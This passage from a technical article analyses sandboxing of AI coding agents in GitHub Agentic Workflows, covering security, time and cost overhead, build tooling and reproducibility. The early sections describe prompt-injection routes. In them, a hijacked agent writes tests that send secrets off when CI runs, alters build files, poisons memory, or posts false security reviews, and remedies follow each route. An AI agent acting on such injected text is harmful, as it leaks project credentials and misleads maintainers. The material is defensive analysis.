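Staging keeps the agent away from the credentials, but another workflow may later run the agent's code on a runner that holds them. Suppose the attacker's issue leads the agent to write a new test that also reads the environment variables and sends them to a server. In the agent's sandbox, those variables would contain no keys, and the firewall would block the connection. The project's CI workflow then runs the same test on an ordinary runner, which may have a cloud key for integration tests and no firewall.

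GitHub's restrictions on forks don't apply when the agent's branch is in the project's own repository, which is where the last job normally puts it. Text from a stranger can therefore become code that GitHub treats as if a colleague had pushed it.

One of two ways to exploit this is to edit a workflow file. Under `pull_request`, GitHub uses the workflow file from the pull request, so an edited file could read the repository's stored secrets and send them elsewhere. Agentic Workflows protects `.github/` by default, and GitHub refuses a push that changes workflow files unless the token has the `workflows` permission, which the job's ordinary token can't have. An author who wants an agent to maintain workflows must set up a GitHub App, turn on `allow-workflows` and lift the file protection, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

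The attacker's other option is to change the code that the workflow runs, rather than the workflow file itself. If CI runs `make test`, the attacker can change the tests, the program under test or the `Makefile`. GitHub's published list of protected files includes `package.json` and `setup.py` but not `Makefile`. Adding it would close one gap, but the tests also run the project's source code, which a bug-fixing agent has to be able to change.

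In this second route, a workflow creates the pull request. If it uses the ordinary `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the pull request doesn't start CI, according to GitHub's *Triggering CI* as of February 2026. GitHub introduced this rule to prevent workflows from triggering each other endlessly, but it also means that a person has to act before CI runs the agent's code.

The rule is inconvenient because maintainers want to see test results before they spend time on a patch. GitHub therefore lets workflow authors supply a second token, which the last job uses to push an empty commit that starts CI. The agent never gets this token, but its code runs in CI before anyone has read it. The setting is also easy to overlook, because the system uses a token stored as `GH_AW_CI_TRIGGER_TOKEN` even if no workflow file mentions it.

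Agentic Workflows can also keep an agent's notes between runs, so an attacker who controls one run could leave false information for the next. The specification requires separate storage for each trust level, which keeps a run that reads strangers' text from writing to the memory of a run that reads only merged code. This addresses the kind of sharing that exposed Cline's release workflow, but only for the agent's memory, and the project's package caches need the same separation.

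### Closing the route, and what it costs

Protected paths are the easiest remedy, since GitHub turns them on by default and they need no attention until a patch touches one. But they prevent the agent from finishing some legitimate work. If the date bug comes from an outdated library, the proper fix is to change a dependency list, and the rule will refuse that change or pass it to a person. Protected paths also don't block attacks through ordinary code.

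A project can require approval before CI runs on the agent's branch. This covers both routes if the approver reads the whole patch first, including the tests. Reviewing every patch takes a maintainer's time and delays the results, and the maintainer has to judge the code without knowing whether it works. People under time pressure may approve the run without reading the whole patch, just to see the results.

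GitHub is previewing a feature that lets administrators restrict who can trigger workflows and through which events, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. By default, anyone with write access can trigger them. An administrator could use the feature to keep an agent's account from starting CI. GitHub's automatic hold on suspicious runs is less reliable for this purpose, because a malicious test can look like any other test.

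The most thorough remedy is to run CI for the agent's branches without secrets. The workflow gets a read-only token, no stored keys and no cache that a release workflow will load. Malicious code in a test then can't steal much, so maintainers can let CI start automatically. The project must still protect its workflow files, or the agent's patch could restore access to the secrets.

With this remedy, tests that need a cloud account or a licensed service can't run until somebody has reviewed the patch, so the team has to maintain two sets of tests and will find some failures later. This hardly matters for a library whose tests run entirely on one machine, but if a service depends on several paid systems, the early results may not help a reviewer much.

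These remedies all apply before the merge. Afterwards, the agent's code is part of the main branch, and the release workflow will run it with the publishing token. No pull request setting changes that, so merging the code means trusting it with the token.

### What is left for a human reviewer

Even perfect rules would let through a permitted comment with false content. A hijacked review agent can post one comment, within the length limit and without links, that calls a dangerous change safe, as in GitInject's attacks on reviewers. The specification's list of remaining risks includes content that seems legitimate but is inappropriate.

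To limit the damage, GitHub advises workflow authors to let agents submit only reviews that comment, without approving or blocking, so that a false review doesn't count as an approval. It also attaches each review to the exact commit that the agent read, so an attacker can't get a clean review and then make it appear to cover newer code. But nobody checks a comment before it appears. GitHub's "staged mode" shows a preview and publishes nothing, which is useful for trying out a workflow but isn't an approval step.

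Patches get more scrutiny because a person normally decides whether to merge them, unless the author has enabled merging by the agent. Projects can review the code in a staged patch much as they already review outside contributors' code, but running CI on it is different as long as the agent's branch gets secrets that a fork wouldn't. An agent can also produce patches much faster than most outsiders, and the limit of one pull request applies to each run, so frequent runs can still fill the queue.

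A human reviewer has knowledge that neither model has, such as whether anyone asked for the change. A hidden instruction to a model also doesn't work on a person in the same way. But the reviewer usually starts from the agent's description and tests, and an attacker who controls the agent controls both. Subtle flaws are also hard to spot, and a reviewer without security training could easily miss one like the timing flaw in GitInject.

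More automatic review doesn't remove this problem. Before GitHub's Copilot cloud agent completes a pull request, it checks its own code for security issues and has Copilot's code review check it too. This probably catches many ordinary mistakes, but it may also make human reviewers less careful, and an attacker's text could mislead both the agent and the code review.

Human review works best when the patch is small and the reviewer knows what it should contain. A fix for an empty date should change a few lines of the parser and add a test, and a network call in that test would stand out. GitHub's default limits allow patches of up to 1,024 KB, or about 26,000 lines at 40 characters each, which nobody will read closely. A team that relies on review should lower the limits to what its maintainers will read, perhaps five files for a bug-fixing agent, and accept that the agent's larger fixes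 will fail.

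## How much time and money does the isolation add?

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the fix for the date bug passes through three jobs, one each for the agent, the threat detection and the write to GitHub. Without separation, one job could write the patch and open the pull request, with no scan. The time that separation adds is roughly

$$T_{\text{added}} = F + S + n\,d + (k-1)\,W + \sum_{j}\,(Q_j + U_j + X_j + C_j)$$

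- *F* is the time to download container images that the runner doesn't have yet, and *S* is the time to start the sandbox.
- *n* is the number of requests that go through a proxy, and *d* is the delay the proxy adds to each.
- *W* is the time the agent's commands would take without a sandbox, and *k* is the factor by which the sandbox slows them. If *k* is 1.05, they take 5% longer.
- Each extra job *j* waits for a runner (*Q*), sets it up (*U*), transfers files (*X*) and does its own work (*C*), which for the detection job is the security scan.

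### A worked example

Suppose the agent works on the bug for eight minutes. Setting up a runner takes about 1.5 minutes per job, according to GitHub's *Billing*. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), commands on the local machine took an average of 39% of the total time across three coding benchmarks, which would be 187 seconds of the eight minutes. Every other value in the table is an assumption.

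| Part | Values | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image download | 20 s | 20 s |
| Sandbox start | 5 s | 5 s |
| Proxied requests | 200 requests, 20 ms each | 4 s |
| Slower commands | 5% of 187 s | 9 s |
| Detection job | 10 s queue, 90 s set-up, 5 s transfer, 60 s scan | 165 s |
| Write job | 10 s queue, 90 s set-up, 5 s transfer, 15 s work | 120 s |
| Total | | 323 s |

A single job would take 9.5 minutes including set-up, and the separated version takes just under 15. The two extra jobs account for 88% of the difference. Under these assumptions, a team that wants faster results has more to gain from reducing the number of jobs than from changing the type of sandbox.

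Most of the added time is also fixed, so it lengthens short tasks proportionally more. If the agent only needs a minute to label an issue, separation roughly triples the total time, from 2.5 minutes to more than 7. The delay matters if someone is waiting, but a maintainer who reads the agent's pull requests the next morning won't notice an extra five minutes.

A real run of Agentic Workflows usually starts with another short job that checks whether the agent should run. GitHub estimates that this job takes 10 to 30 seconds, plus the usual set-up. The example leaves the job out because it is there to save time and money by cancelling unnecessary runs.

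### Downloading and starting the sandbox

Downloading an image can take much longer than starting it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container with three Python packages, including the large machine-learning library PyTorch. With nothing stored on the host and a 1 Gbit/s connection, the container was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the package layer took 15.0 seconds of that, and starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1 seconds.

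Large images can also start slowly after the download. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran Claude Code on 144 software repair tasks, each in its own container, on a 24-core desktop with 128 GB of memory. The images were between 2.9 and 17.3 GB. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48% of total task time, not counting the download. Tasks averaged 5.8 minutes with one model and 10.8 with the other, so start-up probably took minutes.

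Most of the delay came from matching the image's files to the container's separate set of user accounts, which takes longer for bigger images. The researchers used Podman, an alternative to Docker, so a team with a different set-up may not see this delay. The agent's program would also have to start even if there were no container. GitHub's default design needs less in its image because it uses the tools installed on the runner. Five seconds is therefore a plausible assumption for that design, but an optimistic one for a team that puts its whole build environment into an image.

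Much of microVMs' reputation for starting almost instantly comes from Firecracker, which Amazon built to run them for services such as Lambda. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* gives the project's own figures of a start in under 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB of extra memory. That time covers starting a small virtual machine with a minimal Linux system, but not downloading an image, installing the project's compiler, copying the repository or starting the harness. A slow start would be very noticeable in Lambda's short functions, but Docker's microVM example in GitHub Actions ran for 11 minutes and 16 seconds, of which 125 milliseconds would be about 0.02%. There is no run without isolation to compare it with.

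*Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) starts a small virtual machine in a few milliseconds, about ten times faster than restoring a microVM from a saved state. Programs in C, C++ or Rust have to be recompiled for it, which would be inconvenient for most CI projects, and the time saved would not be noticeable in a ten-minute job.

Start-up time matters if every tool call gets a fresh sandbox. An agent that makes 100 calls would lose 200 seconds if each sandbox took two seconds to start, but only one second if each took 10 milliseconds. For this reason, *Sandlock* (2026) describes a way to restrict ordinary Linux processes that is meant to start in less than 10 milliseconds. It gives the example of a Python command that finishes in 50 milliseconds, which is too short to justify preparing a container. A team that keeps one sandbox for the whole job waits for start-up only once and can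 mostly ignore the delay.

### Slower commands and requests

A slow sandbox matters more when the agent spends a larger share of its time running commands, and measurements of that share differ widely. Zheng and colleagues found that tools took 13–24% of the whole task, including start-up. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), running commands took only about 2% of the time with each of three models. The tasks probably explain much of the gap, since Zheng's agents repeatedly ran test suites. An agent that only reviews a patch is probably near the low end, where a sandbox could double the time of every command without adding much to the total.

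An ordinary container shouldn't slow computation much. gVisor adds work to each system call, so it slows builds that open thousands of small files more than long calculations. Good timings for coding agents are hard to find. Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 test cases with and without gVisor, but the results gVisor published show only whether the tests passed, not how long they took. According to those results, slower system calls made some timing-dependent builds fail more often. A bug in gVisor also kept a terminal program using 96.6% of a processor core when it should have been idle, until the engineers fixed it.

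A team considering gVisor should therefore time its own build. If commands took 50% longer instead of 5%, the worked example would take another 84 seconds. That is noticeable, but less than the time needed to set up one extra job.

The delay per proxied request is also poorly documented, but it's easier to bound. A model takes seconds to reply, so an extra 20 milliseconds per call hardly matters. Installing packages is the worse case because it can involve thousands of requests. At 20 milliseconds each, 2,000 requests would add 40 seconds if they ran one after another, but the actual delay is probably shorter because package managers make many requests in parallel and reuse connections.

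### What GitHub charges for the extra jobs

According to GitHub's *Actions runner pricing*, a standard Linux runner with two processors costs $0.006 a minute, and GitHub rounds each job up to a whole minute. The rounding adds more to the bill for designs with many short jobs. The table applies the price and the rounding to the worked example, assuming that GitHub bills set-up time but not queue time.

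| Job | One job for everything | Separated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 9.5 min, billed as 10 | 10.1 min, billed as 11 |
| Detection | none | 2.6 min, billed as 3 |
| Write | none | 1.8 min, billed as 2 |
| Total | 10 min, $0.060 | 16 min, $0.096 |

Isolation adds 3.6 cents per run, or $36 per thousand runs. Many projects won't pay this, because GitHub doesn't charge public repositories for standard runners and gives private ones a monthly allowance. The Team plan's allowance is 3,000 minutes, enough for 300 single-job runs or 187 separated runs.

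GitHub's *Cost Management* gives much lower monthly totals, which conflict with other figures on the same page. It estimates about 100 minutes for 100 pull request reviews. But each run has at least two jobs, each with 1.5 minutes of set-up, which comes to at least five minutes per run after rounding, or 500 for the month. The minutes on a team's own bills are a better basis for its budget.

The write job needs little computing power, so a team may be able to run it on a one-processor runner at $0.002 a minute, which would save less than a cent per run. A team can also use its own machines, which GitHub currently doesn't charge for. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a charge of $0.002 a minute for them from March 2026, then postponed it after complaints. With that charge, the six extra minutes would cost 1.2 cents.

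On a team's own machines, the cost is hardware, and memory is likely to run out first. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent's program used about 185 MB when idle, but test runs and other commands raised memory use to between 2 and 4 GB in some tasks. At those peaks, a machine with 128 GB has room for 32 to 64 agents. Separating the agent from the runner adds little memory use if the proxies are small, but a microVM needs enough memory set aside for the peak, or the tests may crash.

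### The scan and the upkeep

The model that scans the patch probably costs more than the runner it uses. Suppose it reads 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) and writes 1,000, at assumed prices of $3 and $15 per million. The scan then costs 10.5 cents, about three times as much as the extra runner minutes. This charge also applies to public repositories, since free runners don't include the model. The scan would cost more if the patch were large or the harness queried the model several times.

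GitHub has a separate setting for the detection model, so a team can choose a cheaper one. With a model at a third of the price, the scan would cost 3.5 cents, but a weaker model may miss more threats.

For most teams, staff time will cost more than either. Agentic Workflows changed quickly during 2026, and some changes required edits or affected security without any visible failure. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 18 March describes a release that replaced one automatic restriction on what agents can read with another, and includes an instruction to remove an old setting from workflows. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 25 May reports that Gemini's replies sometimes arrived in fragments, which caused the threat scan to report no verdict, and that the way the software chose Claude's permission mode could silently switch off the list of allowed tools.

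If someone spends two hours a month on such changes at $100 an hour, upkeep costs $200 a month. The runner minutes and the scan together cost about 14 cents per run, so it would take roughly 1,400 runs a month to match the cost of upkeep. With 100 runs a month, upkeep would make up more than 90% of the added cost. This favors sharing one set-up across many repositories and, for a small project, using one of the simpler designs.

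The first installation also takes time, and how much depends heavily on the project. A team whose tests need only public packages may finish in an afternoon, while one with private registries and unusual tools could need much longer.

### When the proxy affects the bill

Bugs in the isolation software can also raise costs. GitHub is withdrawing releases 0.68.4 through 0.71.3 of Agentic Workflows because of a bug that affected billing. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Agentic Workflows Firewall*, a copy of the firewall's project page from May 2026, has the same kind of notice for firewall versions 0.25.21 through 0.25.39. Both notices advise users to upgrade as soon as possible, but they don't describe the bug or how much it cost anyone.

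The firewall could plausibly cause such a fault because its credential proxy can also manage Anthropic's prompt caching, which lowers the price of text the provider has processed recently. If a bug broke the caching, each turn of a long conversation would cost more, but the agent's work would look normal.

A team therefore wouldn't notice the problem from the results. GitHub's tool estimates the cost of each run from token counts, but GitHub warns that the estimate may differ from the provider's bill, so it's worth comparing the two after each upgrade. GitHub also lets authors limit the number of turns and the amount of text per run. These limits help against runaway agents, but a spending limit in the provider's account is safer because it still works if the proxy miscounts.

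An attacker can also exceed GitHub's daily limit by using several accounts, because the limit counts each user's runs separately.

### Keeping images and sandboxes ready

The simplest way to reduce start-up time is to keep the images on the machine. The firewall's `awf predownload` command fetches its images ahead of time. This works on a team's own runners, but on a standard hosted runner each job gets a new machine, so the download only moves to an earlier step.

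For hosted runners, GitHub offers custom images with the tools already installed, but only on its larger runners, which are never free, even for public repositories. A public project that switched to a four-processor runner to save a 20-second download would pay about 19 cents instead of nothing for the 16 minutes in the example. Storage beyond the plan's allowance costs $0.07 per GB a month, and every retained version counts toward the total. Four versions of a 150 GB image would cost $31.50 a month on the Enterprise plan, which includes the first 150 GB.

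A pool of sandboxes that are already running removes most of the wait. Royal and Hockin (2026) write in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that Google's Kubernetes service delivers 90% of sandboxes from such a pool within 200 milliseconds. This is a vendor's figure, given without the workload or the hardware. Google also refills the pool from suspended virtual machines, which it says cost a fraction as much as running ones.

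The pool costs money even when nobody is using it. At GitHub's rate for two processors, used here only as a yardstick, one machine running all month would cost $259. In the worked example, the pool would save at most 25 seconds per run on the agent's runner. Over a thousand runs, that adds up to about seven hours of waiting but only $2.50 of runner time. A pool is worth paying for when people wait for the results or when many teams share it.

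The host can save time by loading a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory, instead of repeating the start-up. According to *Aquifer* (2026), snapshots are the main way to speed up microVMs, because each microVM needs its own virtual devices and kernel objects and the host can't simply duplicate a running one. *Taming Serverless Cold Starts Through OS Co-Design* (2025) reports that the host's part of restoring a virtual machine takes a few milliseconds, and that housekeeping in the guest's kernel can then delay the program by several more.

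Loading the project's software takes longer. Sivaraman and colleagues restored 50 container snapshots with different Python packages and found that each took about 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 milliseconds per megabyte, so a 100 MB snapshot would take about 0.6 seconds. In a separate test with three common packages, loading a package from disk took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds, while restoring a snapshot that already contained it took at most 0.42 seconds.

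It is hard to know what to put in the snapshot. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent needed new packages after its first turn. Storing a snapshot for every combination of packages quickly takes up too much space. To match 90% of one group of 9,325 requests exactly, they would have needed 1,306 snapshots and 351 GB, so they use a few shared snapshots and load whatever is missing. This is easier in CI because a project usually lists its dependencies, so one snapshot per project may be enough until the list changes.

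A snapshot copies any key in memory into every sandbox restored from it, so the team should take the snapshot before any key or outsider's code enters the sandbox. Segarra and colleagues add that the restored system must refresh its source of random numbers. Otherwise, two sandboxes could generate the same secret values.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have timed the same CI task with and without separation. Tencent's paired runs come closest, but they cover only gVisor and report correctness rather than time. Zheng and colleagues ran every task in a container, so their data can't show what an agent would have done without one. GitInject compared defences but didn't measure the time they added.

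A useful study would give the agent the same bug, commit, prompt and model version on the same type of runner, in several arrangements:

- one ordinary job, with the keys on the runner
- the agent in a container, with the proxies next to it
- the same container with separate detection and write jobs
- a microVM in place of the container, with the same separate jobs

It should test each arrangement with and without stored images, and record the billed minutes, the cost of the model and the time for each part of the formula. It should do the runs in random order, because queues and networks are slower at some times of day.

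The overhead is hard to measure mainly because agents rarely do the same thing twice. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times and got 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. In the worked example, isolation adds only 38 seconds on the agent's own runner. If other tasks vary as much as the one Zheng and colleagues ran, a study would need about 100 runs of each arrangement to reliably detect that difference. The extra jobs add nearly five minutes, so a handful of runs would show their effect.

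Researchers could measure the smaller effects more cheaply by recording an agent's commands once and replaying them in each arrangement. This removes the model's variation and directly estimates how much a sandbox slows the commands. But a replay can't show how an agent reacts to a blocked download, for example by spending five more turns looking for another source. So the study also needs live runs, and it should report the cost per accepted fix, because a cheap run that fails has to be repeated.

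## Does the agent still get the build environment it needs, and can a run be repeated?

To fix the date bug, the agent has to run the project's tests, which need the right compiler or interpreter, the project's libraries and any other programs they call. A GitHub-hosted runner comes with many of these tools, and earlier steps in the workflow can install the rest. A bare container has almost none of them, so many coding agents fail in one.

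In March 2026, GitHub explained why it decided against installing the tools a second time inside the container. Workflow authors already prepare the runner with ready-made actions such as `setup-python`, and a second set-up would duplicate that work. The container is also behind the firewall, so installing tools there would mean letting the container reach more destinations, and an agent hijacked by prompt injection could try to send data to any of them.

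### Borrowing the runner's tools

GitHub's compromise is the read-only mount mentioned earlier, which lets the agent use the runner's own tools without being able to change them. Its descriptions from February to May 2026 together give this sequence:

1. Ordinary workflow steps prepare the runner, for example by installing Go 1.25. They run outside the firewall, so the agent's allowlist doesn't need the sites they download from.
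2. The firewall software starts the agent's container and mounts the runner's directories in it under `/host`, which makes them visible there without copying them. System directories such as `/usr` are read-only.
3. It covers selected paths with empty temporary directories, so the agent finds nothing there.
4. It starts the agent with `chroot`, a Linux function that makes a process treat a given directory as the top of the file system. When the agent runs `/usr/bin/python3`, it gets the file at `/host/usr/bin/python3`, and Python finds its libraries in their usual places.
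5. It restores the runner's `PATH`, the list of folders that the shell searches for programs, so the agent finds the tools that the earlier steps installed.

`chroot` is a weak boundary on its own, because a process with root privileges can usually escape it. According to GitHub, the agent therefore runs under the runner's ordinary user account, and before the agent's command starts, the software drops the capability to call `chroot` again. The network restrictions still apply, because `chroot` only changes which files a process can access.

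The agent can still install packages in the project's folder, but it can't add a system library with `apt-get`, because that requires writing to the read-only directories. An author who knows that the tests need such a library can install it in a step before the agent starts. Otherwise the agent discovers partway through that the library is missing and may spend several turns trying to work around it.

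The agent also needs enough time to use the tools. As of April 2026, GitHub's default limits were 60 seconds per tool call for Claude, 120 seconds per tool call for Codex, and 20 minutes for the whole job. A C++ project that takes five minutes to compile would exceed both tool limits, so the workflow author has to raise them. For large C++, Rust or Java projects with builds of 10 to 30 minutes, GitHub suggests allowing the job one to two hours.

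GitHub also suggests compiling the project beforehand and caching the result so that the agent doesn't have to wait. Its example does this in a job named `setup`. Jobs normally run on separate machines, so anyone who copies the example should check that the compiled files reach the agent's runner.

### What the home directory exposes

GitHub's descriptions of what the agent can see and change differ, probably in part because the software was changing. The March date below is that of the blog post, and the other dates are those of the saved copies of the documentation.

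| Account | What the agent can see | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub, 3 February 2026 | any file that the runner's user can read | home directory and `/tmp` |
| GitHub, 9 March | the whole host file system, except hidden paths | what it needs for its job |
| GitHub, 29 April | the host file system, except the Docker socket | home directory, workspace and `/tmp` |
| GitHub, 1 May | some system directories, the home directory and `/tmp` | home directory and `/tmp` |
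| GitHub, 21 September | "limited filesystem mounts" | no details |

The March and April accounts may be compatible, because the software could mount everything read-only and then mount a few writable directories on top. All three accounts that list writable directories include the home directory. The March post doesn't name the hidden paths, which may include some files in the home directory. Until a team has tested this, it should assume that the agent can read and change everything in the home directory.

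On a new hosted runner, the home directory probably contains little worth stealing until the workflow adds credentials, which many common tools save there by default. npm keeps registry tokens in `.npmrc`, `docker login` can leave a password in `.docker/config.json`, and Amazon's tools use `.aws/credentials`. GitHub warned in February that the agent could read `.ssh` and `.aws`. A permanent machine is riskier because its home directory may also contain keys that an administrator left there.

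In February, GitHub advised keeping secrets in environment variables rather than in files. But the same page lists environment variables among the things the agent can read, so this may only move the secret from one exposed place to another. As with private packages, it's safer to finish the downloads and delete the login file before the agent starts. The fake-secret test for environment variables also works for these files.

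Write access creates a separate risk because an injected agent could edit a shell start-up file or replace a program in `.local/bin`. A later step on the same runner might then run the attacker's code outside the container. On runners without `sudo`, for example, GitHub's installer can put the Copilot program in `.local/bin` and add that folder to the `PATH` of later steps. On a reused runner, the altered file could also affect other jobs.

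### Tests that start their own containers

Some test suites don't work in this container, such as those that use Testcontainers, a library that lets a test start a real database in a container and remove it afterwards. The library sends commands to the Docker daemon through a socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`. GitHub replaces that socket with an empty device file to keep the agent from escaping through the daemon, so these tests fail.

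If the tests only need a database to connect to, the workflow can start one before the agent runs. *Running GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw) on self-hosted runners*, a guide to the third-party tool `gh sr`, describes this setup for PostgreSQL and Redis. On the runners it covers, the network rules need an exception to let the agent connect. This setup doesn't help tests that have to start, stop or configure their own containers.

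Such tests can use the private Docker daemon in a microVM. Docker tried this in its August 2026 example with a small Java service that registers users. The project required email addresses to be case-insensitive, but the code stored them as typed, so the same person could register twice.

The agent used the microVM's daemon to start a container with Maven, a Java build tool, and the tests used the same daemon to start a PostgreSQL container. The existing tests passed. The agent added a test with two addresses that differed only in case, saw it fail, changed one line of the program and ran the suite again. A separate job opened a draft pull request with the new test and the fix. The run, including all these steps, took just over 11 minutes.

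Docker published this single successful run to promote its product. It planted the bug, and the prompt told the agent which test to write. The final suite had only two integration tests. The run is good evidence that container-based tests can work in this set-up, but we can't use it to estimate how often a larger suite would fail or run out of memory.

The microVM shares the workspace with the runner but has its own file system, so the agent doesn't get the runner's tools, a problem GitHub's mounts were designed to avoid. The sample therefore downloaded Maven and Java as a container image, and its allowlist included GitHub's bundles for container registries and Java packages. According to Docker's *Workflow patterns*, removing a sandbox deletes the images inside it, so a workflow that creates a new sandbox for each run has to download them each time. If the tests don't need containers, a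 team can choose a sandbox template without Docker, which the company says uses fewer resources.

The sample also needed a Docker username and a personal access token, which the workflow uses to log in and download the sandbox template. A team therefore has to store an extra long-lived credential to protect its other ones. The workflow logs in before the agent starts, and the microVM doesn't need the token. Still, the team should use a Docker account that can't publish images or read private ones. Under the `pull_request` trigger, workflows for pull requests from forks don't receive stored secrets, so this sandbox presumably couldn't start in them.

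The shared workspace also lets the agent alter build files that a later step runs outside the microVM. Docker warns that the agent can alter Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically, in the same way. In Docker's clone mode, the agent gets a private copy of the repository and can only read the original. Someone then has to transfer the agent's changes but can inspect them first.

### Linux, Docker and Kubernetes

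GitHub Agentic Workflows runs only on Linux machines with Docker, and as of 24 October 2026 it didn't support macOS or Windows runners. According to GitHub, macOS runners can't run the containers that the firewall needs. An agent can still edit the code of an iPhone app, but Apple's build tools have to run in a separate, ordinary job. The agent can't compile its change and correct the errors unless the team sends the build results back to it in another run.

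Teams that run their own machines have further requirements to meet. Docker's microVM needs KVM, the Linux kernel's support for virtual machines. The standard container design needs a working Docker daemon, which is hard to provide on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a cluster of machines. GitHub's Actions Runner Controller, which runs Actions on Kubernetes, puts each runner in a pod, a group of containers that share a network address.

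For agents, the pod needs a second container, or sidecar, that runs the Docker daemon. GitHub requires this sidecar to be privileged, which gives it nearly all of root's powers over the cluster machine it runs on. The runner's own container needs no special privileges, but it sends commands to the daemon through a local network port. An attacker who controls the runner can therefore have the daemon start any container they like, and could probably use that to take over the cluster machine.

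The agent shouldn't be able to reach that port, because its container is on a network with no route to it. But if a later step runs the agent's code directly on the runner, as `make test` would, that code can reach the daemon. A company that runs agents this way should therefore reserve some cluster machines for them alone. The guide to `gh sr` suggests Sysbox, which can run Docker inside a container without full privileges, but `gh sr` doesn't set it up automatically, and GitHub's own instructions are written for the privileged sidecar.

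The sidecar also makes it harder to share tools. The daemon can only mount files it can access, and most of the runner's files are in a different container. As of August 2026, GitHub solves this by copying the runner's system programs into a Docker volume, a storage area managed by the daemon. The project's folder is on a disk that both containers share.

Tools installed by actions such as `setup-node` can still be missing, because they normally go into a folder under `/opt` that the daemon can't access. GitHub's workflow prints a warning when this happens and suggests a folder under `/tmp` instead. According to the same guide, `/tmp` may not be shared either, so a team should confirm that the agent can run the installed tools. Before version 0.82.5, the agent could also find the project's folder empty and stop without doing anything.

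Running several agents on one ordinary machine also causes conflicts. GitHub designed the system for hosted runners, which give each job a new machine, so its workflows use fixed folder names, network ports and container names. According to *Running GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw) on self-hosted runners*, each workflow refers to the folder `/tmp/gh-aw` about 80 times and deletes it during set-up. A new job could therefore delete the files of one that is still running.

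To avoid this, `gh sr` gives each runner a privileged container with its own Docker daemon. It deletes leftover containers, networks and temporary files before and after each job but keeps the downloaded images to save time. An attacker who took over the inner daemon could leave an altered image behind for the next job. A project that handles text from strangers would be safer starting each job with an empty image store, though downloads would take longer.

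### Running a job again in the same environment

If an agent's fix fails unexpectedly, a maintainer may want to run the task again under the same conditions. They can keep most of the environment the same by pinning it, which means specifying exact software versions. The agent may still make different choices, even with identical tools.

GitHub Agentic Workflows does some of the pinning when the author runs `gh aw compile`. This command turns the author's Markdown file into a normal GitHub workflow, stored as a `.lock.yml` lock file. In that file, it replaces the version label in references such as `actions/checkout@v4` with a commit identifier. An action's owner can move the label `v4` to different code, but a commit identifier depends on the content, so it always refers to the same code.

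Looking up these identifiers requires access to GitHub's API, which some tokens don't have, so the compiler saves them in a second file, `actions-lock.json`, and reuses them. According to GitHub, the compiler tries to pin every action, but some references can remain version labels. An author who needs an exact record should search the lock file for any remaining labels.

Authors can also pin container images by digest, a code calculated from the image's contents. GitHub offers this for images a company copies to its own registry, and requires it when a company replaces the firewall's images. Docker's sample pins its Maven image this way, so the agent gets the same Maven and Java versions each time.

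Pinning an action fixes its code but not what that code downloads. An example in the April 2026 version of GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* starts Copilot's command-line program with the label `@latest`, so two runs a week apart may use different versions of the program, even with the same firewall.

| Part of the run | How to keep it the same | What may still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runner's tools | name an operating-system version and exact tool versions | other software that GitHub updates in the runner's image |
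| Project's packages | commit the package manager's own lock file | packages the agent adds, or versions the registry removes |
| Cached files | require an exact match | content from an earlier run with the same key |
| Prompt | record the commit of the Markdown file | text that the workflow inserts from an issue or pull request |
| Model | name a specific version | the provider's service, and random variation |
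| Issues and comments | save what the agent read | anything the agent looks up live |

The agent in GitHub's design uses the runner's tools directly, so a run is harder to repeat when those tools change. The default runner label, `ubuntu-latest`, moves to a new version of Ubuntu from time to time. Choosing `ubuntu-24.04` fixes the Ubuntu version, but GitHub still updates the software in the image. A request for Go 1.25 also allows any of its bug-fix releases. Putting the tools in a container image with a fixed digest would keep them the same, but the team would have to maintain the image. This option is easier to choose on GitLab, which runs its sandbox inside a Docker image that a project can replace with its own.

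Two runs with identical lock files may have different prompts, because GitHub loads the Markdown instructions when the workflow runs and an author can change them without recompiling. Settings such as permissions and allowed domains are part of the lock file and change only when the author recompiles.

Caches can also bring in old files unnoticed. In GitHub's example for Go, the cache's name includes a hash of the project's dependency list. If the list changes, GitHub finds no exact match and loads the most recent cache whose name begins with `go-` and the operating system. This saves time, but the files then depend on which job ran last. If a run must be repeatable, the workflow's author can remove this fallback or start with an empty cache.

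Pinned software doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes the pin, which matters for programs that guard credentials. Isolation tools also change often. Docker's *release notes* (2026) list breaking changes in version 0.53.0 of its sandbox tool, published on 11 November. A sensible routine is to upgrade on a schedule, test the new versions together and keep the old lock file for comparison. Automatic update tools may interfere with this. Dependabot, GitHub's dependency updater, proposes new versions of the actions inside compiled workflows, but GitHub tells workflow authors not to merge these proposals because the versions have to match the compiler.

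### The same task, a different answer

An agent can behave differently in two identical environments. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead the agent to open another file or try another fix. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times and got three different solutions. Naming a model in the workflow keeps the results from being affected by a change in the default model, but the provider can still update the service or retire the named model.

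The agent's inputs also change between runs. When a maintainer repeats a run from last week, the issue may have new comments, and somebody may have merged code that affects the bug. The agent may find the pull request from its own earlier run and decide that no work is needed. Saving the issue's text and the starting commit removes much of this variation, but only if the agent uses the saved copy instead of querying GitHub again.

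A team therefore can't learn much from a single repetition. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 80% of runs. Over three runs, it will fail at least once about 49% of the time, even if nothing changes between runs. A maintainer who upgrades the firewall and then sees a failure could blame the upgrade by mistake. As with timing, a fair comparison needs many runs of each setup.

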